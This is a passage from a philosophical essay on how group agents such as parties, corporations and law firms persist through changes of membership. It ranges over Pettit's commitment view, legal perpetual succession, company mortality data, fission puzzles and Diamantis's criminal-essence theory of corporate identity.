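Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, doubts that different majorities can contradict each other. He describes a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. Two want diving to replace one of the programmes, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. Each majority is a different pair, so the viewers merely disagree, as do A, B and C. Calling them inconsistent seems to assume that they are already one agent, when the need for consistency was meant to explain why a group becomes an agent.

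Townsend finds a partial answer in Pettit's work. Unlike the viewers, who have no common purpose, each member of a court or a party intends that the members achieve something together, and so has a personal reason to avoid incompatible decisions. Townsend is less satisfied with the next step, in which the members respond by changing how they decide, because this looks like the act of a group agent that does not exist yet. He tentatively suggests that a group's standing as a person depends partly on whether other people recognise it as one.

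This problem mainly concerns how group agents begin, and an established party already has its procedures. But if Townsend is right about recognition, it may matter for persistence too. Whether the party in September is the same one that spoke in March might then depend partly on whom the voters hold to the tax promise.

### Three new members

Suppose A, B and C all leave in July, and D, E and F replace them under the party's ordinary rules. The newcomers all think more defence spending would be a waste of money, and in September they want to spend more on schools. Why should they regard the June decision as theirs?

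The new members have a practical reason to honour the party's earlier decision. Voters know the party by its announcements, and they will stop trusting it if those announcements lapse whenever the members change. This is a good reason, but people who had simply bought the party's name would have it too, so it does not make the decision the new members' own.

Pettit's answer depends on the word "we". Suppose a man knows what someone called PP believes and what those beliefs imply. This gives him no reason to change his own mind unless he also knows that he is PP. Similarly, D may know what the party promised in June just as she knows what its rivals promised, but the promise constrains her vote only if she thinks of it as what "we" said. Pettit concludes that the members of a group agent have to think of its record as "ours". This explains how the June decision can influence people who had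 no part in it, but leaves open whether D is right to say "we".

Pettit's later account of membership is more helpful. He argues that a group agent works only because its members, founders and latecomers alike, knowingly go along with what it requires of them, even if they aren't glad to. A worker who takes a job to avoid starving still knowingly plays a part in the firm. If D, E and F use the party's procedures in September to decide its policy on schools, they rely on the rule that such votes settle what the party thinks. The June vote settled the party's policy on defence under the same rule, so they cannot reasonably treat that policy as somebody else's opinion.

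This argument seems sound, but it does not oblige the newcomers to spend more on defence. The party's procedures presumably also allow it to revoke a decision. The newcomers have to start from the June decision and then either act on it or withdraw it.

The argument also depends on how D, E and F joined. They are members because the party admitted them under its rules. Strangers could copy the party's resolutions and feel bound by them without becoming that party. A set of commitments therefore cannot identify a group on its own, and neither can an organisation chart.

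### Decision structures and shared reasons

The philosopher Peter French gave an influential account of such rules in 1979. He argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of posts and levels of authority and a set of rules, usually found in company policy, for recognising which decisions are the corporation's own. If a sales manager signs a ten-year contract, the structure determines whether the firm has made a commitment or the manager has exceeded her authority, and the answer would be the same if every employee were new.

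Pettit says that what he and List call a group's organisational structure broadly corresponds to French's idea. He explains its importance with the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A corporation or a church has procedures for making plans when circumstances change, so it can revise its beliefs and intentions as events require. Pettit holds that a group agent must be able to do this whoever its personnel are.

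Carol Rovane, another philosopher of group agency, requires more than procedures. For her, an agent is a point of view from which someone deliberates and acts, and rational unity makes it one agent. An agent has rational unity when its thoughts form a single basis for deciding what to do and it tries to resolve conflicts among them. Rovane argues that this unity always takes effort and will, and that even a human being does not have it by nature. One human being may contain several points of view, or contribute to one that many people share. When people reason as a group, some of their thoughts belong to the group's point of view, and each person is left with less than a whole human life of their own.

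Pettit rejects this last step. He thinks the individual human being always comes first and decides whether to act for the group or for herself. On his account, the party continues because D, E and F keep choosing to act for it. On Rovane's account, it seems to continue as long as somebody makes the effort to reason from its point of view. If that effort stopped, the agent would be gone, even if the staff still came to work and the charter was still in force.

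Rovane also thinks that List and Pettit are wrong to start by trying to repair voting. People often vote the same way for different reasons, which then lead them to different answers on the next question. For example, A may have voted for more defence spending because she feared an invasion, and C because he wanted shipyard jobs. If the shipyards close in August, the newcomers D, E and F can look up what the party decided, but the party had no single reason that they could check to see whether it should reconsider. If A and C had decided from shared reasons, the newcomers could have reasoned from those. Rovane offers her account as a standard, not as a claim about how large groups usually work. The further a group is from meeting it, the less clear it is that the group is really an agent.

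### Changing its mind

If D, E and F vote in October to drop the defence increase, nobody will conclude that a new party has formed. The view therefore cannot require a group to keep every commitment, and its defenders need to explain how revising a commitment differs from becoming a different agent.

Pettit's account of commitment suggests how they might do so. Someone who merely reports an intention and then fails to act on it can say either that she misread her own mind or that she has changed it. If she *avows* the intention, she gives up the first explanation, and if she *pledges* it, she gives up both. Pettit argues that a group always does more than report its intentions, because its authorised voice creates them. The party therefore can't claim that in June it was wrong about what it intended, but unless it made a pledge, it can say that it has changed its mind. Pettit adds that a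 group can pledge its intentions but not its beliefs, since it can't control what the evidence will show.

A revision is a change that the group treats as needing an explanation. D, E and F revise the June decision if they withdraw it, tell the people who relied on it why, and reconsider whatever depended on it. If they gave it no weight in their discussions, and so saw nothing to withdraw, they would be reasoning as a new agent under an old name. Both cases could produce the same budget, so one would have to know how the members reached it to tell the cases apart.

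### The party that breaks every promise

If the party wins an election and breaks every promise it made, voters will be angry with it because they think it made the promises. But if a group had to keep its commitments to persist, the party in government would be a new one that had promised nothing, and no group could ever break a promise. The same absurdity arose with Lasagni's committee, which could escape its charter by violating it. The claim that a group agent lasts only as long as it keeps to its commitments is therefore false if taken literally.

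A party that breaks its promises may still be an agent. If it lies to voters in order to win office, for example, it may be following a single plan very consistently. Pettit does say that it is hard to see how a group could generally tolerate inconsistency and still be an effective or credible agent. But even if a party stopped being an agent for this reason, it would not have become a different agent.

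A more promising view requires only that the group accept a duty to answer for its commitments, not that it keep them. A party that apologises for a broken promise, makes excuses or defends its change of policy treats the promise as its own. This view fits Pettit's idea that a person is an agent whom others can hold responsible when its judgments and actions are inconsistent. It also explains why a group can change nearly all its policies and still continue one line of thought.

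But groups often refuse to answer for their past. Suppose the party's leaders say that the promises were the old leadership's, not theirs. Most voters would take this as an evasion, and a woman who denies having made a promise is still the woman who made it. Accepting a duty isn't enough to make a group the same one either, since heirs accept other people's debts without becoming those people. Defenders could say instead that the party persists as long as other people are *entitled* to hold it to its promises, whatever it accepts. But they are presumably entitled to do so because it is the party that made them. If so, the entitlement depends on its being the same party and can't also explain why it is the same party. Joseph Butler made a similar objection to Locke's theory of personal identity in 1736, arguing that consciousness of being the same person presupposes that one is.

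The duty to answer is therefore a better test of whether a group still pursues its goals and honours its commitments than of whether it is the same entity.

### Hobbes's spokesperson

Hobbes's theory easily explains how the promise-breaking party remains the same group. As Pettit describes it, the members of a company of merchants or a commonwealth agree to follow one spokesperson, who decides what the group wants and believes, revises this when necessary, and gives the members their tasks. Whatever the spokesperson declares to be the group's intention is its intention, because the members have authorised him to speak for them all. On this theory, a group lasts as long as somebody has the authority to speak for it. It can lose all its members, change its mind or break its word and still be the same group, provided that authority continues.

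A group agent's persistence is most at risk when its spokesperson dies. Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that a state therefore needs an "artificial eternity", which a right of succession provides. When the ruler dies, somebody else must already be entitled to take over.

Pettit thinks that a group with Hobbes's spokesperson is barely a group agent, since we could just as well describe a single individual, the ruler, who has got other people to pursue his desires in the light of his beliefs. Townsend reports that List and Pettit call the theory a "redundant realism", because we can already say everything it implies by talking about individuals. Hobbes also allowed a majority of the members to serve as the group's voice. This version is open to a different objection, since majority votes by A, B and C would require the party to do three things that it cannot do together.

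For persistence, the important difference between Hobbes's and Pettit's groups is whether new decisions must fit earlier ones. Hobbes's group adopts a voice that already exists, either a ruler's or a majority's, and nothing in the authorisation requires today's orders to be consistent with yesterday's. A sensible ruler will try to be consistent, but his successor may have entirely different aims and ignore all his commitments. On Hobbes's theory the commonwealth is still the same one, so it would still owe its foreign debts. Pettit's members construct their group's voice by checking each vote against earlier ones, so past decisions bear on every new one. If the new ruler checked his decisions against his predecessor's in this way, the state's reasoning would continue as well as its authority.

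Pettit's charge of redundancy may apply to his own view. He accepts that reproducing all the members' judgments and their willingness to follow a procedure would also reproduce all the group's judgments. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, argues that analysing groups at the level of individuals undermines List and Pettit's case for real group agents. If Moen is right, there is no party over and above D, E and F whose point of view could last from June to September, though there would still be a record of the June vote and voters who had relied on it.

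## The view that law makes a corporation or state permanent

Suppose the party borrowed money in June, before D, E and F joined, and the lender now wants it back. If the party is a corporation, it owes the money as long as the corporation that signed for the loan still exists. A judge can settle that without deciding whether the party has a point of view of its own. On the fourth view, a corporation's persistence consists entirely in the law treating it as the same corporation, whatever has happened to its people, plans or culture. The central rule is perpetual succession, which lawyers took well over a thousand years to work out.

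### From town councils to kings

The Roman jurist Ulpian stated much of the rule in the early third century, in a passage preserved in the *Digest*, the emperor Justinian's collection of legal writings. He wrote that it makes no difference for town councils and similar bodies whether all the members stay, some stay or all have changed. If only one member is left, he can still sue and be sued over the body's affairs, because everybody's rights have passed to him and because the body's name remains. The first reason sounds as if the rights had belonged to the members all along, and only the second suggests that the body is a separate legal person.

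Medieval church lawyers supplied the idea that a group can be a legal person. In the mid-thirteenth century Pope Innocent IV, a canon lawyer, wrote that a body such as a cathedral chapter counts as one person by a fiction. He concluded that the church could excommunicate the individual canons but not the chapter. English lawyers later relied on the fact that a fictional person also cannot die of old age.

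The leading English case concerned a hospital that did not exist yet. Thomas Sutton obtained a royal charter for it in 1611 but died before it opened, and his heir, Simon Baxter, tried to recover the property. According to Simpluris, a company that administers legal settlements, Francis Bacon argued for Baxter that there had to be a hospital, with land and a master, before anybody could incorporate it. Bacon lost the *Case of Sutton's Hospital* in 1612. Edward Coke, who reported the case, called a corporation "invisible, immortal" and thought that it existed only in the eyes of the law. A University of Oxford (2022) law blog calls Coke's account partial, because he was both a judge in the case and a governor of the hospital. Still, the result fits the legal view, because if Bacon had won, the law could only have given a new status to a group that already existed.

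Blackstone gave the rule its best-known form in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765). He wrote that all the members a corporation has ever had or will have are one person in law, "a person that never dies", just as the Thames is the same river although its parts change every instant. The comparison is an odd one for a legal rule, because the Thames remains the same river through its course and continuous flow rather than by statute. This is closer to what structuralists say about groups.

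Blackstone considered perpetual succession the whole purpose of incorporation, and he inferred that every corporation with several members must have the power to elect new ones. A corporation "never dies" only in the sense that it does not die when a member does. If it failed to elect new members and all the existing ones died, it ended. Blackstone also lists an act of Parliament and the surrender or forfeiture of its charter as ways for a corporation to end. Its land then went back to whoever had given it, and its debts disappeared.

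The permanence of a king was harder to explain, because a king is a single human being. Ernst Kantorowicz, in *The King's Two Bodies* (1957), describes how Elizabethan lawyers gave the king a natural body, which ages and dies, and a body politic, which does neither. One of his main examples is a dispute in the early 1560s over a lease that Edward VI had granted as a boy. An ordinary landowner might have escaped a lease he made as a child, but the judges held that the king's body politic is never under age. The lease therefore stood, even though Edward had died and his sister Elizabeth was now queen.

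The doctrine left gaps. Until the 1690s, for example, an English Parliament ended when the monarch who had summoned it died. Lawyers had made the king a corporation with one member. The legal historian F. W. Maitland thought in *The Crown as Corporation* that they would have done better to treat the whole realm as a corporation of many members, as they once seemed likely to do. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes points out that whole assemblies die too, so a republic needs its "artificial eternity" as much as a monarchy does.

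### Dartmouth College

In 1769 the royal governor of New Hampshire issued a charter for Dartmouth College in the name of George III. In 1816 the state legislature tried to take control of the college by adding trustees and a board of overseers, and the old trustees sued. Daniel Webster, the college's lawyer, told the court in *The Dartmouth College Case* that the charter had made twelve trustees a corporation with "perpetual existence".

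The United States Supreme Court decided for the trustees in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v Woodward* (1819). It held that the Revolution had not dissolved the college's charter, although the king who granted it no longer ruled there. It also held that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair, so the legislature could not materially change it without the corporation's consent.

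In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, Chief Justice John Marshall calls a corporation an "artificial being" and a "mere creature of law". He counts immortality and individuality among its most important properties, by which "a perpetual succession of many persons are considered as the same". The word "considered" is cautious, since one can treat many people as the same for legal purposes without believing that they are. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) warns that scholars, including its own author, have read too much into two sentences of the opinion.

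The decision seems to conflict with those sentences, because one might expect lawmakers to be free to change a mere creature of law, and the Court held that they were not. But two laws were involved, and the Constitution outranked the legislature's acts. Justice Joseph Story pointed out in a separate opinion that a legislature could reserve the right to amend a charter when it granted one, and many states then did so. The law can therefore make a corporation more or less permanent.

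### What perpetual succession does

The village school's charity shows why people would want this device. Suppose its five trustees own a playing field in their own names and each serves for ten years. On average one leaves every two years, so the charity needs about fifty new deeds in a century, and if somebody forgets one, a former trustee's heirs may have a claim to the field. If the charity is a corporation, it owns the field throughout and nobody has to transfer anything. Marshall had this in mind when he wrote of the "perpetual conveyances" that incorporation avoids.

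It also settles who promised the school its annual grant. The corporation made the promise in 1990 and is still bound by it in 2020, while the retired trustees owe nothing. Older reference works describe this in two ways that are easy to confuse. According to StudyLight's *Corporation*, an old encyclopaedia entry, a corporation's rights and duties "descend to the successive members". According to an old law dictionary's entry *Corporation*, members succeed each other "so that the body continues the same". The first sounds like inheritance, with a new debtor in each generation, while the second describes one debtor that persists. The school gets its money either way, but the charity remains the same entity only under the second description.

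A partner who can withdraw his share at any time can also wreck a business that has tied up the money in ships. Investors in the Dutch East India Company, which the Dutch state chartered in 1602, expected to be able to withdraw their money after ten years. According to *The Emergence of the Corporate Form*, the state overruled their rights in 1612 and locked the capital in. Investors who wanted to leave then had to find buyers for their shares, so the company kept its ships and forts when its members changed.

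The Dutch East India Company's novel form seems to have been unplanned. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2013), in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*, attribute it to a series of repairs to a flawed design. A corporation can also last without permanent capital. According to *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (2017), the English East India Company, chartered in 1600, kept liquidating its funds and raising new ones until 1657. The study attributes the Dutch company's two-century lead in Asian trade to its earlier adoption of permanent capital. But permanent capital did not make the Dutch company permanent. Its charter ran for limited terms, and the Dutch state let the last one expire at the end of 1799.

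### Protecting a firm from its members' creditors

Even if the members cannot withdraw their money, the members' own creditors may try to take it. In *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006) use the term "entity shielding" for the rules that limit this. They imagine a medieval Florentine merchant who is a partner in a cloth workshop in Florence, a trading firm in Bruges and a bank in Rome. To add figures to their example, suppose that the workshop has assets worth 100 florins and owes a wool supplier 80, and that the Bruges firm fails with unpaid debts of 120. The example ignores the other partners.

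- With no shielding, all the creditors rank equally. There are claims of 200 on assets of 100, so everyone gets half and the wool supplier receives 40.
- With weak shielding, the workshop's own creditors come first. The supplier receives 80 and the Bruges creditors share the remaining 20, but they can still force the workshop to pay out the merchant's share.
- With strong shielding, which modern business corporations have, the Bruges creditors can't break up the workshop either. They can only take over the merchant's stake in it.
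- With complete shielding, which charities have, they get nothing from the workshop at all.

Partners can promise each other not to withdraw, and Hansmann and colleagues find that they have done so for as long as records go back. But these promises don't bind the partners' personal creditors. Each partner would have to persuade everyone who ever lent him money to give up any claim on the firm. He alone would pay the higher interest those lenders would demand, while all the partners would benefit from the firm's cheaper credit. Each would therefore be tempted to leave the waiver out, and the others would rarely find out. Only the law can solve this problem, by binding personal creditors without their consent.

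This is the best argument for giving law a large part in explaining how firms last. Without the law's protection, one member's gambling debts could close the business even if all the members kept their commitments. But something can help a firm survive without being what its survival consists in. Food keeps a person alive, but nobody thinks that being the same person consists in eating. Hansmann and colleagues define a legal entity as a distinct pool of assets that backs debts. This definition suits their purpose, but a pool of assets need not make judgments or pursue goals.

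### How long companies last

The law may allow a corporation to exist forever, but many companies do not last long. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied 26,561 companies that had traded publicly in North America between 1950 and 2009. It estimated a half-life of about ten years, meaning that half of any group of new entrants would be gone after a decade.

If a constant fraction λ of the surviving companies disappears each year, the share left after *t* years is e^(−λt) and the half-life is ln 2 / λ. One of the study's estimates of λ is 0.058, which gives a half-life of 0.693 / 0.058, or about 12 years. Two other methods give 10.5 and 10.8 years. A fourth method gives 7 years, but it leaves out companies that were still trading when the data ended, and the researchers think it is too low.

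They found that the death rate hardly depends on age, apart from a safer period in the first few years. Companies die quite fast, but one that has been listed for forty years is about as likely to vanish in the next year as one that has been listed for ten.

This study counts a company as born when it first reports sales in the database and as dead when it stops. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45.1% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. Another 2.8% went private, which removes a company from the stock market but leaves the legal person intact. An acquired company may also live on as a subsidiary, or the merger may end its separate existence, and the figures do not distinguish the two. The half-life therefore measures how long companies stay listed and independent, not how long legal persons last. It is consistent with perpetual succession, which does not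 prevent a company from being bought.

The study's figures for very old companies are also uncertain, because they depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies followed the same pattern, about 4,500 would last a hundred years and none would last two hundred. They assume a death rate of 0.1 a year, which corresponds to the seven-year half-life. With a half-life of ten years, nearly 100,000 would last a hundred years and about 95 would last two hundred. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the sixty years of data.

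They also mention Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder that is said to date from AD 578 and went into liquidation in 2006, when another company bought its assets. Japan had no general company law before the 1890s, so Kongo Gumi was a family business without corporate status for most of its history. If the traditional date is even roughly right, the oldest firm in the world lasted more than a thousand years without perpetual succession.

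### A shell company and a resistance movement

The pump maker from earlier could sell its factory, brand and customers to a competitor that also takes on all 400 employees. The old company would stay on the register, with one director who files a form each year, but it would have no business, plans or opinions. Legally, this shell would still be the firm founded in 1950, and the people making the same pumps under the same managers would work for a different one. The shell would still be that firm if a stranger bought it ten years later and used it to open a bakery.

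This view gives an employee injured at the factory in 1985 a sensible answer about whom to sue, though the shell may have no money. It is hard to accept as an account of a group agent, because the shell has no beliefs or aims apart from its legal obligations. A defender could compare the shell to a sleeping person, since its owner can appoint new directors tomorrow. But a sleeping person still has beliefs and aims, and the new directors would be starting another agent that uses an old company.

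British law can revive a company after it has ceased to exist. When a court restores a dissolved company to the register, the law treats the company as if it had never been dissolved. A company that did not exist on a given day in 2015 could therefore, after a court order in 2018, count as having existed on that day. This works as a rule about who owns property and who can sue, but it would be very strange as a fact about when something existed.

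Conversely, a group agent can persist without legal recognition. In May 1943 Jean Moulin brought France's main resistance movements, parties and unions together in the National Council of the Resistance. The Germans arrested him less than a month later. Georges Bidault took his place, and in March 1944 the council adopted a programme for France after the war. No court in occupied France would have enforced a contract with the council, and its members risked death. Yet it continued as the same body under its new leader. One could reply that Charles de Gaulle's Free French recognised it, or that it had rules of its own. But if a group's own rules count as law, the legal view becomes hard to tell apart from the view that a group is its structure.

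Maitland noted in *State, Trust and Corporation* that many of his contemporaries rejected the old idea that a corporation is a fictional person and thought its personality as real as anyone's. On their theory, the law registers a group agent that already exists, much as it registers a birth, and the register can be wrong. It would be wrong about the shell, which is still registered although its group agent no longer exists, and about the council, a group agent that was never registered. This theory makes Bacon's argument about the hospital look stronger than it did in 1612.

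States raise a further difficulty because they cannot get their permanence from a state's law the way corporations do. A general who seizes power may abolish the constitution and its rules of succession. International law generally treats the state and its obligations as surviving such a change of government. But that law rests largely on what other states accept, and they sometimes disagree about which state they are dealing with.

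## The view that the answer depends on why we ask

When a state divides, two states sometimes each have a good claim to be the old one, so other countries can disagree about which state they are dealing with. Firms, parties and churches also divide, and these divisions are a problem for all the views discussed so far. Some philosophers and lawyers conclude that the right answer to "Is it the same group?" depends on what the person asking wants to know.

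### One firm becomes two

Suppose a law partnership called Marlow has twelve partners and two offices of equal size. In 2020 the partners quarrel and split the firm in half. Marlow North and Marlow South each get six partners, half the clients and a copy of the old partnership agreement, and each honours the old firm's promises. Some criteria count a later firm as the same as an earlier one if it continues the earlier firm's members, roles or commitments well enough.

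1. Marlow North continues Marlow well enough. If the southern partners had simply retired, everybody would have said that the northern office was still Marlow. So Marlow North is Marlow.
2. Marlow South continues Marlow exactly as well, so Marlow South is Marlow.
3. Identity is symmetrical and transitive, so Marlow North is Marlow South.
4. But they are two firms, and one of them may sue the other next year.

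A merger leads to the same contradiction in reverse. If the merged firm is identical to each of the two firms that formed it, those two were already one firm before the merger.

The law can choose between the two halves by letting only one keep the old registration. Philosophers can add the condition that a group survives only if it has a single good continuer, in which case Marlow ended in 2020. This condition avoids the contradiction, but it makes Marlow North's identity depend on events in another city. If the southern partners had all stopped practising law a week before the split, Marlow North would have been the old firm, even though its own people, clients and rules would have been the same.

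### Shared pasts and counterparts

Hawley favours four-dimensionalism, the view that objects extend through time, which offers a way to resist the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* (2004) points out that conjoined twins who shared a hand could both wear the same glove. Similarly, Marlow North and Marlow South could be two objects that share all their temporal parts up to 2020. On this view there were two objects all along, so the first two steps of the argument are false if "Marlow" names the shared part, and ambiguous otherwise.

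Diamantis (2019), in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*, says that a merged firm existed before the merger in two separate parts, and that afterwards there may be three entities on one path through space and time, the merged firm and both of the originals. He considers this a small drawback. It seems larger when a firm splits, because it implies that there were two law firms sharing one bank account in 2015 because of a quarrel five years later. The philosopher David Lewis replied to this kind of worry that someone who crosses two roads where they run together counts one road. Likewise, a client in 2015 could be right to say that she had hired one firm.

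The philosopher August Faller prefers stage theory, which uses the same temporal parts differently. On this theory, the name "Marlow" refers at any moment to a brief stage, whose past and future depend on its counterparts at other times, as they do in Wilhelm's theory. The one firm in 2015 has two counterparts in 2025, and each of them used to be Marlow. This doesn't make them the same firm, because being a counterpart of something is different from being identical to it. *The Stage Theory of Groups* uses the name "stage theory" for a different theory, on which a group is a fusion of its stages and so is spread out over time.

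Faller gives two arguments based on how groups split. First, groups really do divide and merge, so a theory of groups has to cover fission, even though philosophers sometimes dismiss the fission of human beings as a pathological case. Second, he finds it implausible that two groups occupied the same place before a split. Four-dimensionalists who identify firms with the long objects have to say that they did, as do some of their opponents.

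The first argument is right, but it doesn't favour stages over long objects, because long objects can also handle a split. The case for stages therefore depends on the second argument, whose force is uncertain. Anyone who thinks that the Supreme Court and an ethics committee with the same nine members are two groups already accepts that two groups can be in one place. But the Court and the committee have different rules and powers while they coincide, whereas the two Marlows of 2015 differ only in what will happen to them later, so it is much harder to believe that there were two.

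*Dissertation Summary* argues that neither theory is necessary, and that Faller's cases can be explained without temporal parts. It also argues that four-dimensionalists must either say that you belong to a group that includes all the Ancient Egyptians or give up their preferred solution to puzzles about vagueness, which requires them to accept that very many collections of things make up a further thing. They could reply that such an object exists but isn't a group. They would then have to explain what makes something a group, which they can't do with temporal parts alone.

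Stage theory also has a drawback: strictly speaking, no firm lasts longer than a moment. Instead, a counterpart relation links a firm at one moment to firms at other moments, and there are many such relations to choose from. A historian might trace Marlow through its culture, while its landlord might trace it through the lease. According to Faller, one point in favour of temporal parts is that they help explain why the way a group persists varies with the context.

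### What people want from a successor

In 1971 the philosopher Derek Parfit drew a more radical conclusion from fission. He imagined that surgeons put the two halves of one man's brain into two new bodies, and that both patients wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim than the other. Yet he is related to each of them as closely as he would have been if the other transplant had failed, and in that case we would have said that he survived. Parfit inferred that this kind of psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and that it can hold between one person and two later people even though identity cannot.

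This fits many of the people who dealt with Marlow. A client whose lawyer and files are now at Marlow North has what she wanted from the old firm, and she doesn't need to care whether Marlow North is identical to it. But a firm differs from Parfit's patient because some of what matters can't pass in full to both successors. Each half of Marlow can keep all of its rules and know-how, but they have to divide the money. If the old firm had 100,000 set aside for pensions and each half took 50,000, a retired clerk who is owed 80,000 can't get the full amount from either half alone. She has a good reason to ask which half owes her the money, and an account of the firm's culture wouldn't help her.

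### The trait that caused the crime

Diamantis has developed a criterion of corporate identity specifically for deciding whom to punish. Criminal law punishes only the person who committed the crime, a rule he calls the identity principle. To apply it to a corporation, a court must know whether the corporation on trial is the one that broke the law. He proposes that, for this purpose, a corporation's identity lies in its "criminal essence", meaning the trait of the organisation that caused the crime. That trait might be a culture of meeting sales targets at any cost, or a gap in the procedures for preventing illegal conduct.

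Under the Criminal Essence Theory, a court first identifies the trait that caused the crime, then determines which present-day corporation, if any, still has it. That corporation must also have inherited the trait from the original offender, so an unrelated corporation with equally bad procedures is not guilty of the crime.

Suppose the pump maker's ship-pump division bribed harbour officials in 2015. The court finds that the division's salespeople earned nothing unless they won contracts, and that nobody checked what they paid agents. In 2018 the firm turns the division into a separate company.

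- If only the ship-pump division worked like this, and it still does, the new company is the one that committed the crime. The old firm is not, although it has the original name, charter and directors.
- If the whole firm worked like this and both companies still do, both are the criminal. Current law generally treats both as potentially liable whatever their habits.
- If both have introduced proper pay and checks, neither is the criminal, and there is no corporation left to punish.

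Now suppose the pump maker had kept the division and merged with a careful competitor. If the competitor's accountants took over all payments and its pay scheme replaced the pump maker's, the guilty corporation no longer exists. If the pump maker's methods survived or spread, the merged company is guilty, including the part that used to be honest.

These verdicts depend on the court finding the right cause, and Diamantis admits that business scholars do not know for sure which traits cause corporate crime. He also leaves open what to do with a firm that is halfway through its reforms. His theory covers only punishment, not who should compensate the victims or give back the profits from the bribes.

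### A school that changed its courses

Diamantis's case for the theory relies partly on experiments about ordinary judgments. De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues (2015), in *Normative judgments and individual essence*, ran four studies with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online job marketplace. In the first, 234 people each read about a country, band, university, conference or physics paper that became better or worse. The country, for example, went from mostly teaching free speech to mostly teaching discrimination, or the other way round. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the thing was no longer the same. The average rating was 5.67 for things that got worse and 4.99 for things that improved.

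The second study, with 244 people, found that the result depended on participants' own values. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to say that a scout club or conference had lost its identity when it moved in a liberal direction, and liberals were more likely to say so when it moved in a conservative one. The third study, with 216 people, repeated the first with added questions. Whether people thought the thing had kept its "true essence" statistically explained the difference between improvement and decline, but whether they still classed it as a country or a band did not.

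In the fourth study, 640 people read about the Iserlohn Institute, a fictional school in Nazi Germany that taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Some read that academic work was the school's real essence and that the ideology was a thin veneer. Others read the reverse. Then a new rector abolished one of the two kinds of course, which made four versions of the story:

| Essence of the school | Courses abolished | Mean agreement that it was no longer the same |
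|---|---|---|
| Academic | Academic | 6.00 |
| Academic | Nazi | 4.45 |
| Nazi | Nazi | 5.46 |
| Nazi | Academic | 4.04 |

People were more inclined to say the school was no longer the same when it lost its essence, whether that essence was good or bad. The differences are large, but the story had told readers what the essence was. The two lower averages are slightly above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so even when the school kept its essence, people on average did not say it was still the same. Some may have meant only that it had changed a lot.

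Diamantis (2022) writes in *Corporate Identity* that a neutral change, such as turnover in the school's administration, did not have the same effect. The study cannot show this, because a new rector took over in all four versions.

The findings may even count against Criminal Essence Theory. According to De Freitas and colleagues, people assume by default that a thing's essence is good, so they tend to regard it as the same thing when it improves. A corporation that gets rid of the trait behind its crimes has improved, so ordinary people should be fairly willing to say that it is still the same corporation, unless they already thought its essence was bad. Diamantis accepts that nobody has settled how people judge business corporations, which they tend to regard with suspicion. He also mentions a rival finding by Rose, Schaffer and Tobia that continuity of purpose drives such judgments. If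 that is right, people should readily judge that a pump maker that stops paying bribes and keeps making pumps is the same firm. The four studies asked people about sameness but not about whom they would punish.

### Does reform wipe out guilt?

A man who robs a bank and then reforms is still guilty of robbery, so it may seem unfair that a corporation could escape in this way. Diamantis answers that we give some moral weight to the plea "I'm a different person now", and he suggests that time limits on prosecution may partly reflect the same thought. He adds that courts can inspect a firm's pay scheme and procedures but have no comparable way of inspecting a person's motives. These replies show at most that reform should count for something. We usually treat it as a reason for a lighter sentence, which still holds the reformed robber responsible for the robbery.

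His practical arguments are better. At present a firm that investigates itself may uncover evidence that prosecutors can use against it, so it may be safer not to look. If reforming itself cancelled its liability, the firm would have a strong reason to find and fix the problem. Fines also fall largely on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. Courts can still punish the wrongdoers individually, though sometimes a corporation breaks the law without any one person committing a crime.

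Crime might then become more attractive, and Diamantis suggests that courts could make up for this with heavier penalties. Suppose a bribe earns a firm 3 million but carries a 40% chance of a 10 million fine. The expected fine is 4 million, so the bribe doesn't pay. If being able to reform in time cuts the risk to 20%, the expected fine falls to 2 million and the bribe does pay. Doubling the fine to 20 million brings the expected fine back to 4 million, but only if the firm has 20 million. If the firm is worth 12 million, the expected fine cannot exceed 2.4 million, so the bribe still pays.

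A firm could also plan to commit a crime, keep the profits and then immediately reform. Diamantis thinks this opportunity would be rare and that no firm could use it twice, because a truly reformed firm would have lost its tendency to commit such crimes. But one large fraud may be enough, and the owners could try again with another company.

### One firm for tax and another for crime

Suppose that the pump maker also underpaid its taxes in 2015, and that it reformed completely in 2019 without splitting or merging. The tax office will treat the reformed firm as the firm that owes the tax, while Criminal Essence Theory implies that it is not the firm that paid the bribes. But the firm that owed the tax in 2015 was the firm that paid the bribes. If all three statements are about identity, they cannot all be true. Diamantis says that his theory is for criminal law only and that other contexts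 may need a different one, but this restriction doesn't make the three statements consistent.

A four-dimensionalist could say there are two overlapping objects, a taxpayer that still exists and a criminal that ended in 2019. But the bribery is part of both objects' histories, so the taxpayer also paid the bribes and can still be punished for them.

Stage theory does better because "same firm for tax" and "same firm for crime" can stand for two counterpart relations, and a firm may have one of them to the firm of 2015 without the other. But on this theory, no defendant is strictly identical to whoever committed the crime, so the identity principle can only require the right counterpart relation. Diamantis has to rely on the purpose of punishment to show that inheriting a bad trait is the right relation. A legislature that accepted his reasons could act on them without taking any position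 on identity. It could continue to treat the pump maker as the same firm for all purposes and make thorough reform a defence.

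## Do goals survive staff turnover? Routines, memory and culture

Diamantis's theory assumes that a firm can keep the trait that caused a crime after the people involved have left, so newcomers must have picked it up from somewhere. The role and commitment views also depend on something being passed on to new members. A new judge can carry on a court's work in the usual way only if she learns what that way is, and D, E and F can treat the party's June decision as theirs only if they find out about it. A carrier is whatever passes a goal or commitment from one set of members to the next. Someone who thinks a group is just its members would expect its conduct to change when they are replaced.

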